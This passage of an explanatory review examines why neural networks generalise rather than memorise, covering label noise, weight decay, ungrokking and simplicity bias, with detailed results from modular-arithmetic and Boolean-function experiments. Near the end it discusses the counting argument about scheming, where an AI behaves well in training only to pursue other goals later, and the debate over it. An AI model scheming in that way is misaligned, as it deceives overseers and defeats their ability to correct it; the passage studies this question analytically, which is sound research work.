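n* = R / (6.82 − 1.15).

This is about 20 per cent more data than with clean labels. Encoding the exceptions takes 4.40 bits per example at 50 per cent noise and 6.17 at 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the rule can still save more bits than it takes to describe, but only with more than ten times as much data as with clean labels.

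In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits with some labels replaced. They measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the wrong labels beyond what the true digit reveals, then divided this by the entropy of the wrong labels to get a score between 0 and 1. The score rose on the training images as the networks fitted more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels, as it should, since no network can predict random noise.

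In one condition every training label was wrong. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The networks could evidently still recognise the digits and had learned that the correct digit is never the label, even though this regularity saves only log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = 0.15 bits per example.

### Networks trained on wrong answers

Power and colleagues had already tried this on small transformers, and described what such a network has to represent as "a simple function + k exceptions". Their networks fitted the training set about equally fast however many swapped answers, or outliers, it contained. Up to 1,000 outliers had little effect on generalisation, but larger numbers shrank the range of training-set sizes at which the networks generalised. In Shah's summary, grokking mostly still happens with 1,000 outliers and mostly stops at 2,000.

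The effect is in the direction that the formula for n* predicts. On a 97 × 97 table with half the cells in training, 1,000 outliers are 21 per cent of the examples and raise the critical size by about half. With 2,000 outliers, or 43 per cent, the critical size is 2.3 times the original. But the rule plus 2,000 exceptions would still take 2.8 fewer bits per example than memorising the table, or about 13,000 fewer in total. Unless a small transformer needs more bits than that to encode the rule, the shorter solution was available and most networks failed to reach it. Their usual limit of 100,000 updates may have been too low.

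Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, looked inside networks that had learned both the rule and the exceptions. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both the training set, including the corrupted answers, and the unseen sums.

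The two jobs fell largely to different neurons. As in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the neurons that compute the rule have weights that rise and fall in regular waves. Doshi and colleagues scored every neuron by how close its weights came to a single wave, and found one group with high scores and another with low ones. They then removed neurons one at a time:

- Starting with the least wave-like neurons, accuracy on the corrupted answers fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen sums and on the uncorrupted training sums stayed high.
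- Starting with the most wave-like neurons, accuracy on unseen sums fell, and the network went on reproducing the corrupted answers.

This is good evidence that "rule plus exceptions" describes the network's actual structure as well as its outputs. The team also varied the weight decay, with the following results at 35 per cent corruption:

| Weight decay | Corrupted training answers | Unseen sums |
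|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | Right |
| 5 | Partly memorised | Right |
| 15 | Replaced by the true answers | Right |
| 20 | At chance by the end | Right at first, then at chance |

The adjusted loss predicts this order. With 10 per cent noise, a network that computes only the rule can give the rule's answer a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over the other 112 answers. Its loss is then 1.15 bits per example, exactly the number of bits needed to store the exceptions. At the two-part rate, where a bit of description counts the same as a bit of loss, memorising the noise and ignoring it therefore give the same adjusted loss. A smaller penalty on complexity favours memorising the noise, and a larger one favours learning only the rule, until the penalty is so large that even learning the rule raises the adjusted loss.

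The match is only qualitative, because Doshi and colleagues trained on squared error and penalised parameter size. They also attributed the collapse in the last row to particular features of their set-up, and saw it only with certain activation functions and optimisers.

At higher noise, memorised exceptions can overwhelm the rule in a network's answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. At 80 per cent, the networks did poorly on unseen sums. Liu and Lu then broke each neuron's weights down into waves and kept only the strongest one. The stripped-down network was almost perfect on unseen sums, which showed that the original had learned the rule despite its poor test accuracy. The discarded part largely retained the fit to the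 wrong answers.

### How much fitting the noise harms prediction

A learner that has to fit every training answer must store the noise somehow, and the shortest way of doing so turns out to damage its predictions. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, worked this out for the shortest computer program that fits noisy yes-or-no labels. Listing each exception along with its input would be wasteful if the inputs are long. The program only has to get the training labels right, and it can do that without a record of which inputs it was trained on:

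1. Take a family of random-looking functions, each picked out by a seed, that answer "flip" on a fraction q of all inputs, where q is the noise rate.
2. One such function matches all n training labels, flips and non-flips, with probability 2^(−nH(q)). Among slightly more than 2^(nH(q)) seeds, there should be one that works.
3. Write a program that contains the rule and that seed. It computes the rule's answer and reverses it wherever the function says "flip".

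The program's length is about R + nH(q) bits, plus small logarithmic terms. On the training set it is perfect. On new inputs the function goes on flipping answers at the same rate, now with no relation to the actual noise. With 10 per cent noise, the program contradicts the true rule on 10 per cent of new inputs. Measured against new labels that are just as noisy, it is wrong 18 per cent of the time, because the error rate is

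2q(1 − q).

The rule alone would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent. Researchers call an error rate between these two tempered overfitting.

Manoj and Srebro proved that the shortest program approaches this error rate as the data grow. Any program that fits the training set needs nH(q) bits for the noise alone. A program hardly longer than that has no bits left to record which inputs were in the training set, so it must depart from the rule as often on new inputs as on training inputs.

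The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, that no input appears with two different labels, and that the rule is a program of fixed length. If the noise may depend on the inputs, Manoj and Srebro can only show that the error stays below 1 − 2^(−H(q)) in the limit, which is 28 per cent when q is 10 per cent. A learner that trades training error against description length can leave the noise unfitted, and its error approaches that of the best rule.

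Their short program would take far too long to run to be practical, so the result did not apply directly to neural networks. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, extended it to networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. They assume that a fixed "teacher" network produces the true labels and that noise flips fewer than half of them. They place a copy of the teacher beside a second network that stores the flips, and add two layers to combine their outputs. The second network needs about nH(q) weights, close to the theoretical minimum.

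For independent noise, the smallest network that fits the data again has an error rate approaching 2q(1 − q). The proof requires at least 16 layers and many more examples than the square of the number of input bits, but few enough that repeated inputs are unlikely. Harel and colleagues prove a similar result for networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, which is relevant to the later question of how many parameter settings implement each solution.

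Chatterjee and Sudijono let an adversary choose the wrong labels, as long as they are rare. They store each exception in extra layers and show that the error on clean test cases is at most a constant times the fraction of wrong labels, plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The constant increases with the size of the numbers involved, so for primes the wrong labels must be very rare for the bound to be useful.

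The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained generalised better than the shortest possible fit would. When 35 per cent of the training answers were random, the networks memorised them and were still almost always right on unseen sums. For modular addition, the difference in length is small. With 10 per cent noise modulo 113, a list that ties each exception to its own cell takes about 5,100 bits, and the seed trick takes about 4,400. The list is about 700 bits longer, but it leaves every unseen cell correct. A learner that minimised only length would use the seed trick and get a tenth of the unseen sums wrong, so on noisy data the shortest fit is not the one that generalises best.

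### What has to hold

For the rule to win, the difference in training loss must be smaller than the penalty on the memorising solution's extra length. The penalty rate must be above zero but below n / n* times the two-part rate. The training set must be larger than the critical size, which increases with noise, and large enough to rule out shorter wrong rules such as a+b. Training must also be able to find the rule. None of the theorems helps establish this last condition. Chatterjee and Sudijono give no method for finding the shortest network other than searching through all networks, and their result does not cover gradient descent.

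The true rule must also be short in the code used to measure complexity. For one language of nested brackets, Abudy and colleagues started their search from a perfect network of 579 bits, and the search replaced it with an approximate one of 327 bits. The new network fitted the training strings slightly worse, but the total description length, which counts both the network and the data encoded with it, fell by 243 bits. Its test loss was 2 per cent above the optimum. There was too little training data for the exact network's better fit to make up for its extra length.

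The code also determines which of two solutions counts as simpler. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter description than 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). A penalty on squared size reverses this ranking, since the second weight's penalty is about a twentieth of the first's.

On the language of matched a's and b's, a search with the squared penalty on parameter size turned the perfect 139-bit network into a 600-bit one with a test loss 11 per cent above the optimum. When the researchers fixed the architecture and let the search change only the weights, the test loss was practically the same whether they penalised parameter size or description length. A penalty on parameter size can therefore replace one on description length in some settings but not in others.

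## Weight decay as a charge for complexity

Weight decay penalises parameter norm, not description length. It can still favour the generalising solution over the memorising one if the generalising solution fits the same training data with a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues argued that it does, given enough data, and tested this on addition modulo 113. Their evidence is good for that task, but it is much less clear whether a small norm means a short description in general.

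### The price of a confident answer

Weight decay shrinks each parameter by a small fixed fraction at every update. With the settings Varma and colleagues used, the fraction is 0.1 per cent, so a parameter would halve in about 700 updates if gradients from the training loss did not counteract the decay.

The training loss keeps pushing the parameters up even after the network has every training answer right. On one example, the loss is

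log(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is the right answer's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number above one changes no answers, but it raises the margins and lowers the loss. A network can do this just by enlarging its parameters. The benefit shrinks quickly, though. Raising the margin from 4.6 to 9.2 lowers the loss by about 0.01, and doubling it again lowers the loss by only 0.0001. The penalty on norm keeps growing, so training settles where the two forces balance.

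Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the extent to which it produces large scores with small parameters. If two circuits both get the training answers right, the more efficient one reaches a given training loss with a smaller parameter norm. Gradient descent can then lower the sum of the training loss and the weight decay penalty by strengthening that circuit and letting the other shrink, even when the training loss is already close to zero.

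They illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed tables of scores. One table was right everywhere, and the other was right on the training inputs and confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could change only the strength w of each table, and a table of strength w had a norm of

P × w^(1/κ).

The exponent comes from networks with κ layers and no constant terms, where multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the scores by c^κ. P was 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one. The two tables' strengths add up on the training examples, and the split that reaches a given total with the smallest penalty depends on κ. With κ = 1.2, as in the simulation, that split makes the generalising table eight times as strong as the memorising one. With κ at 2 or above, using the generalising table alone gives the smallest penalty.

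When the generalising table was also slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When both tables were equally fast, the test loss fell from the start. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, with P = 4, the test loss never fell. (A later section discusses why real networks learn the rule more slowly.)

The nominal strength of weight decay cannot be compared across training methods. Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size and applies weight decay separately. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that once training settles and the gradients are very small, AdamW acts like a squared penalty of strength ελ, where λ is the nominal weight decay and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the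 effective strength is only 10⁻⁸. The margin should therefore stop growing near log(1/ε), or 18.4, and on addition modulo 31 it levelled off at 17.9. At that margin the training loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the penalty is distinguishing between solutions with almost equal training loss.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that grokking was fastest at a weight decay of 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW and 0.001 for a simpler network trained with ordinary gradient descent. The 5,000-fold difference is mostly due to the different optimisers.

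### What one more example does to efficiency

Under weight decay, a network trained to fit D + 1 examples cannot, on average, be more efficient than one trained to fit just D of them, because it would then have been the better solution for those D as well. A network that computes the rule already covers the added example, so its efficiency should stay the same. Memorising should become less efficient as examples are added, because each new answer needs extra norm.

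By the same reasoning, the critical dataset size, which the previous section derived in bits, should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay penalises the norm of both circuits more heavily but does not change their relative efficiency.

To test the prediction about efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. To get networks that only memorised, they trained one-layer transformers on completely random answers, which a network can only memorise. To get networks that used the rule, they trained on large portions of the true table and kept the networks in which more than 95 per cent of the size of the scores came from the waves cos(w(a + b − c)) of the circular algorithm. They varied the random seed, the weight decay and the number of examples, and recorded each network's parameter norm and its score for the right answer.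 Then they sorted the networks into six bands by score and plotted norm against dataset size within each band.

As the number of examples grew, the norm needed for a given score rose for the memorising networks but stayed flat for the networks that computed the rule. These are the first two premises of the complexity argument, with complexity measured by norm instead of bits.

The norm needed to memorise random answers is probably an overestimate of the norm needed to memorise true sums, because a network can store a + b and b + a as one entry only when the answers are true sums. The norm for true sums should still grow with the dataset, but more slowly.

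Norms also varied widely between seeds. The memorising networks covered a much wider range of norms than the networks that computed the rule, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient. Among the networks that computed the rule, differences between seeds even hid the relation between norm and score, which appeared only among runs with the same seed and dataset. The researchers suspect that the choice of frequencies matters. So rule circuits tend to need less norm than memorising ones, but a particular rule circuit may need more than a particular memorising one.

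In one ordinary run, which the team picked at random, the network had all its training answers right by epoch 200, when its norm peaked. Its training loss and norm then fell together until about epoch 1,500. The network was becoming more confident with smaller parameters, so its efficiency must have been rising. The test loss started to fall around epoch 3,500, and the network generalised well by epoch 6,000.

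### Taking examples away

If networks compute the rule instead of memorising because they have enough data, removing data should make them memorise again. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they computed the rule, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, an effect they call ungrokking.

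The second training set contained only sums from the first, and the rule still got all of them right. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability when it trains on something new, therefore can't explain why the network lost the rule. Nor can a failure to find the rule, since the network started with it. This makes ungrokking the strongest evidence in the paper that training favours whichever solution reaches the same training loss with smaller weights.

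The drop was steep. In 70 runs, each trained on between 390 and 1,494 sums, test accuracy ended at about 70 per cent with roughly 800 to 1,000 sums, or 6 to 8 per cent of the table. If norm tracked bits exactly and the crossover fell in that range, the rule would be about 5,500 to 6,800 bits long, well below the 26,100 bits needed to store the answers that Nanda and colleagues used for training.

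The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also appeared on other modular operations and on tasks that combine permutations, and on most of these the transition point again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Near the critical size, the theory allows training either to settle on one circuit or to keep a mixture that gets only some of the unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues looked for the second outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six runs ended with clearly partial generalisation. In one, test accuracy rose late to 83 per cent and stayed there.

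Many other runs plateaued at a middling accuracy before improving. A network trained on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, perhaps because it had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

Six runs in 200 is a weak result, though the theory did not strictly require any such runs. Varma and colleagues also conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. One network that started from random parameters reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 sums, more than twice as many as in the ungrokking runs that ended at the same accuracy. The networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random parameters, so training from scratch evidently does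 not always find the solution with the lowest loss, even after millions of epochs.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to this account is that the best-known run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, but say the explanation is incomplete, not wrong. Even without weight decay, gradient descent may favour efficient circuits, and weight decay may add to this bias. That would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but still happens.

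Later experiments fit the first half of this reply well. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition and multiplication at once. They generalised on addition after about 16,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.5, 45,000 at 0.2 and 98,000 at 0.1, so the delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay. Without weight decay they never generalised, but if that pattern continues, a weak enough penalty would also delay generalisation past the end of any practical run.

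Some networks generalise without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a transformer with 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The transformer generalised in 20 per cent of runs with no weight decay, 27 per cent at a strength of 0.01 and 90 per cent at 0.1. It never generalised at 1.0, because a penalty that large outweighs the reduction in loss from learning even the general rule.

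Another possible reason networks without weight decay so often fail is unrelated to the complexity of the rule. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these failures to rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. When a network becomes so confident that its margin passes about 16.6, the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are therefore both zero. Learning stalls, sometimes before test accuracy has begun to rise.

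Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113. With the standard loss, the networks only memorised. When the researchers replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalised while their parameter norm rose substantially.

On this account, weight decay helps mainly by stopping the network from inflating its scores. After the network has fitted the training data, most of each update just scales up the existing parameters. In the output layers, the similarity between the update and this scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment. The team built an optimiser that removes the scaling part of each gradient. A transformer trained with it on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 updates, without first going through a period of memorisation.

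The rising norm does not by itself count against Varma and colleagues, because efficiency is score per unit of norm and both can rise together. Prieto and colleagues also cite a theorem of Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that describes a bias close to the one Varma and colleagues had in mind. In networks where scaling the parameters scales the scores, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the norm after it has fitted the data. A solution with a larger margin for its norm is more efficient, so gradient descent can favour efficient circuits without an explicit penalty.

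That bias can act very slowly. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, can be much faster, but they also magnify rounding errors.

Liu and colleagues showed how this happens. The gradient for the right answer rounds to zero while those for the wrong answers do not, which causes a steady drift in the last layer. The drift reinforces itself until some margins fall back below the threshold. The missing gradient then returns, and Adam, which has adjusted to tiny gradients, takes a step about 50 times larger than the one before, so the loss jumps. These spikes disappeared when the researchers calculated the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. On division modulo 97, the operation in the best-known grokking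 run, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy. Some grokking without weight decay may therefore be due more to numerical error than to any penalty on complexity.

However, it can't all be a numerical fault. Barron and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that the gradient no longer rounds to zero, and trained a two-layer network without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61 per cent, then fell to 23 per cent at a spike. With the corrected version, it rose smoothly to 85 per cent. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction sped up grokking and raised final accuracy from 94 to 100 per cent.

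Weight decay is thus not necessary for generalisation, and it may help partly by avoiding rounding errors. But rounding errors are unlikely to explain the results of Varma and colleagues, who calculated the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. They also do not explain ungrokking. If weight decay only removed an obstacle to learning the rule, a network that already computed the rule should keep computing it when the dataset shrank.

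### Other penalties

If weight decay works by penalising complexity, other complexity penalties should work too. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with two other penalties on addition modulo 97. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the parameters, which pushes many of them to zero. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of the separate patterns that make up a matrix, which favours matrices built from few patterns. Both produced grokking, and a weaker penalty again meant a longer delay. Under the L1 penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose while the network generalised.

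They also proved a general version of the result. With a small enough penalty, and under a condition on the starting point, gradient descent first fits the training data and stays close to where it began. It then drifts towards solutions with a low penalty, over a time proportional to

1 / (learning rate × strength of the penalty).

The drift leads to generalisation only if the penalty favours a property that the true solution has. In one of their tests, the true solution was a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The L1 penalty recovered it from a limited number of measurements. Ordinary weight decay also caused a late, abrupt change, but to a solution that did not generalise. Its squared penalty favours spreading a quantity over many small parameters, and the true solution had only a few large ones.

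Parameter norm is also a poor predictor of which networks will generalise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the part of the norm that does not affect a network's training outputs. In standard training on addition modulo 31, every run with weight decay generalised and no run without it did. At epoch 300, this part of the norm was lower in all the runs that later generalised than in any of the others. When the comparison included other learning rules, though, some networks that only memorised had lower values than some that generalised.

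### When a small norm is not a short description

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) give a clear case in which norm and description length disagree at nearly equal training loss. They built a small recurrent network by hand for the language of matched a's and b's. The network counts up for each a and down for each b, so it is correct on strings of any length. They also trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best of these was correct on strings with up to 72 a's, then began to accept strings with one b too few.

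The two networks had the same training loss to three digits, 0.358. The hand-built one needs large weights, many of them 127 or 254, to hold its internal gates fully open or shut so that the count does not leak. Squaring makes the penalty on such weights very large. With a squared penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest total of loss and penalty that the researchers found near the hand-built network was about 37,200, against 42 near the trained one. By description length, however, the hand-built network was simpler, at about 3,900 bits against 5,900, because a number like 127 takes fewer bits to write down than the trained weights do.

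The size of the disagreement depends partly on how the researchers built the network. They chose 127 because it is the largest whole number that fits in seven bits. Somewhat smaller weights would have lowered the norm but risked a slow leak. Their search also covered only a small region around each network, so a correct network with a small norm could exist elsewhere. Still, the two networks have equal training loss, and weight decay would favour the one that fails on new cases.

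Abudy and colleagues found the same tendency across six artificial languages. On four of them, their genetic search from a perfect network ended with test losses that exceeded the optimum by these percentages:

| Language | Description length | Absolute size (L1) | Squared size | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
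| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The negative value can arise because the test set is finite. The searches without a penalty had a cap on network size.)

Penalising description length did not always preserve the perfect network, but the resulting networks stayed much closer to it. A new connection with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the squared norm but does add to the description length. Networks under the squared penalty could therefore add many small connections to fit chance patterns in the training sample. When the researchers fixed the connections and let the search change only the weights, the excess for one kind of brackets fell from 10.7 to 1.2 per cent under the squared penalty. Most of that excess had come from added structure, which ordinary training of a fixed network does not allow.

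These comparisons are less clean than the one by Lan and colleagues, because the flawed networks also fitted the training data better than the perfect ones. A stronger squared penalty might have prevented some of that. When the team started from perfect networks and trained them with gradient descent, test performance again got worse despite the standard penalties. They could not try description length in that setting because it jumps as weights change, which leaves no gradient to follow. This is a large part of why people use weight decay instead.

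### When the two agree

In some networks, norm and description length coincide exactly. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, studied two-layer networks that take yes-or-no inputs and whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks one combination of inputs, and the output is "yes" if any of the combinations is present. Such a network is a logical formula written in parameters. For "x or y but not both", the formula is

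(x and not y) or (not x and y).

One neuron has the weights 1 and −1, and the other has −1 and 1. The squared norm of the layer is therefore 4, which is also the number of times variables appear in the formula. In general, each appearance of a variable requires one non-zero weight, which adds exactly 1 to the squared norm. The smallest squared norm of the first layer for a given function is therefore the length of the shortest formula of this kind.

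Memorising can require a much longer formula than generalising. Suppose there are seven inputs, and the rule is whether an odd number of the first four are on. The shortest formula for the rule has eight combinations of four variables, for a length of 32. A lookup table has one combination of seven variables for each training example whose answer is "yes". With 32 such examples its length is 224, and each further one adds seven.

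Mingard trained these networks by random sampling, with and without a penalty on the norm. On the four-input rule, networks without the penalty found a fairly simple formula that was right on 89 per cent of the test cases. Networks with the penalty found the exact eight combinations and got every case right. For similar rules on five or more inputs, the penalty no longer helped, because the shortest formula was too long. With all seven inputs, that formula takes 448 variables. A program for the same rule fits on one line, but the norm measures how long the rule is when expressed as a network.

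Mingard's networks are much simpler than ordinary ones, and gradient descent cannot train them directly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a related result for looped transformers. It assumes that every weight is a multiple of some fixed step and lies below a fixed maximum. For functions with a large Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest norm that can compute them, suitably scaled, approaches

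K / log₂ K.

The logarithm appears because most of the information in a network is in which weights are non-zero. Specifying a single weight's value takes few bits, since it has only a few possible values, but specifying its position takes about log₂ K bits.

Both results depend on the limited precision of the weights. Each non-zero weight then adds at least a minimum amount to the norm, so the norm effectively measures the number of non-zero weights, and each weight can hold only a limited amount of information. In a network with finely adjustable weights, a connection can add almost nothing to the weight decay penalty and still take many bits to write down. The theorem for looped transformers also concerns only the smallest norm that any network could achieve. Training may end with a norm well above that minimum, as the ungrokking runs showed even for modular addition.

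## How many parameter settings implement each solution

Some networks generalise without weight decay, so if complexity explains why they generalise, something else must favour simple solutions. One possibility is that far more parameter settings compute each simple function than each complex one. If so, trying settings at random until one fitted the training data would usually produce a simple function, even though nothing in the training loss favoured it.

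### Drawing networks at random

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can apparently compute nearly all of them, since training succeeded on all 1,000 functions that the team picked at random.

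They then drew 100 million random parameter settings, without any training, and noted which function each setting computed. If all functions had equal shares of the settings, the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice. In fact some came up again and again, and these were simple. The team measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv score, which roughly counts the new patterns one meets when reading the 128 answers in order. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave the same picture. The probability of drawing a function f stayed below a ceiling of the form

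P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. The ceiling falls exponentially as complexity rises. However, it is only a ceiling. A function that comes up often must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare.

A function's share of the parameter settings can also be expressed as a description length in bits. If one setting in 1,024 computes the function, specifying the function takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, in a code where the network's architecture serves as the programming language. A random search that stops at the first fit therefore favours functions with shorter descriptions in that code.

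Valle Pérez and colleagues checked whether the bias helps generalisation by training the network on half of the 128 inputs and testing it on the other half. They compared it with an unbiased learner that picks uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training half. The unbiased learner almost always picks a complex function and does no better than guessing on the test half. The trained network found simpler functions and made fewer mistakes, unless the target function was close to the maximum complexity.

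### How strong the bias has to be

Even if every simple function is more likely than every complex one, the typical function may still be complex, because there are far more complex functions. In an ideal code, each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. Suppose that each extra bit also makes an individual function 30 per cent less likely. A 20-bit function is then about 2.5 trillion times as likely as a 100-bit function. But there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so as a group they are about 490 billion times as likely as the 20-bit functions. To offset the growth in the number of functions, each extra bit would have to halve the probability of an individual function.

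In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 neurons with tanh, a smooth function that squashes its input into a fixed range. In such a network, drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias. With a standard deviation of 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions at each level of complexity, so the lower probability of each complex function was roughly offset by the larger number of such functions. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks mostly computed complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still some 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

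The team trained both versions from 1,000 random starts for each target function, until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the weakly biased network did significantly worse on the remaining inputs and typically learned a function more complex than the target. The strongly biased network's most common solution was typically simpler than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

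An even spread of probability over levels of complexity is enough to favour a simple target once functions have to fit the training data. A complex function that ignores the pattern has about one chance in 2^64 of matching 64 yes-or-no labels. If the target takes K bits to describe, there are only about 2^K functions at its level, so it has about one part in 2^K of that level's probability. When K is well below 64, the target is more probable than all the complex functions that fit by luck combined. The threshold of about K labels is the critical dataset size again, since a yes-or-no label is worth one bit.

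Mingard and colleagues also tried discarding every solution above a chosen complexity, this time with 100 training inputs. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. The biased network was unlikely to learn complex functions, so allowing them did little harm.

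### Counting functions and weighting them

Joar Skalse (2023) explains in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* why generalisation is puzzling. Of the functions a large network can compute that fit its training data, more generalise badly than well, so networks should overfit if training were equally likely to find any of them.

For addition modulo 113 with 3,831 training sums, each of the 8,938 unseen sums could receive any of 113 answers. About 2^61,000 functions therefore agree with the training set, and only one of them gets every unseen sum right. A function picked uniformly at random from these would, on average, get fewer than one in a hundred unseen sums right. Networks that grok get nearly all of them right, so training does not choose uniformly among the functions.

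In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope also used this failure to challenge an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in a 2023 report. On this argument, there are more ways to be a schemer because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to pretend, whereas only fairly specific goals make it behave well for honest reasons. Belrose and Pope answered that the same style of counting predicts that neural networks overfit, which they mostly do not.

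In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that a sound counting argument does not give every function the same weight. It should use something like a universal prior, in which a function with a description of L bits has a weight of about 2^−L. The numbers for modular addition show how much this changes. Written out in full, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,100 bits. The 2^61,000 functions that fit the training set then have a combined weight of

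2^61,000 × 2^−87,100 = 2^−26,100.

The overfitting functions have a combined weight of 2^−26,100, where 26,100 is the number of bits needed to store the training answers. A rule of R bits has a weight of 2^−R, so it outweighs them if R is below 26,100. The weighted count gives the same threshold as the two-part code, and predicts generalisation where the plain count predicts overfitting.

Belrose and Pope are right that merely counting possible goals doesn't show what training will produce. Hubinger's reply allows for a weighted version of the argument, but that version needs evidence about which motives have the shortest descriptions, or are implemented by the most parameter settings, in a real network, and the results on overfitting don't provide it.

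### Is training like a random search?

All of this applies to ordinary networks only if training picks functions roughly as random sampling would. Mingard and several co-authors tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent on small batches of examples. For networks trained on data such as images of handwritten digits, they estimated how often a random setting that fits the training data would compute each function, and compared this with how often training arrived at that function. The two probabilities roughly agreed on a logarithmic scale, and training found all the functions that sampling made likely. The smaller differences that remained depended on the optimiser and its settings.

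An earlier version of the Boolean study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), used the same idea to predict how complex the functions found by training would be. For each level of complexity, the team multiplied the probability of drawing a function at that level by the chance that the best functions there would fit the training set. The product captured the main trends for both the strongly and the weakly biased network.

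Training is not a random search, though it may reach the same solutions as one. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the number of updates needed to fit the data rose almost linearly with the complexity of the target, whereas the number of random draws would have risen exponentially.

Grokking is a problem for even this weaker claim. A reader who commented on Shah's 2021 issue of the Alignment Newsletter put it as a dilemma:

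- If the rule is simpler than the memorised table, a random search should reach the rule first. Grokking networks reach the table first.
- If the rule is not simpler, a random search might stumble upon it but would soon go back to the table. Grokking networks stay with the rule.

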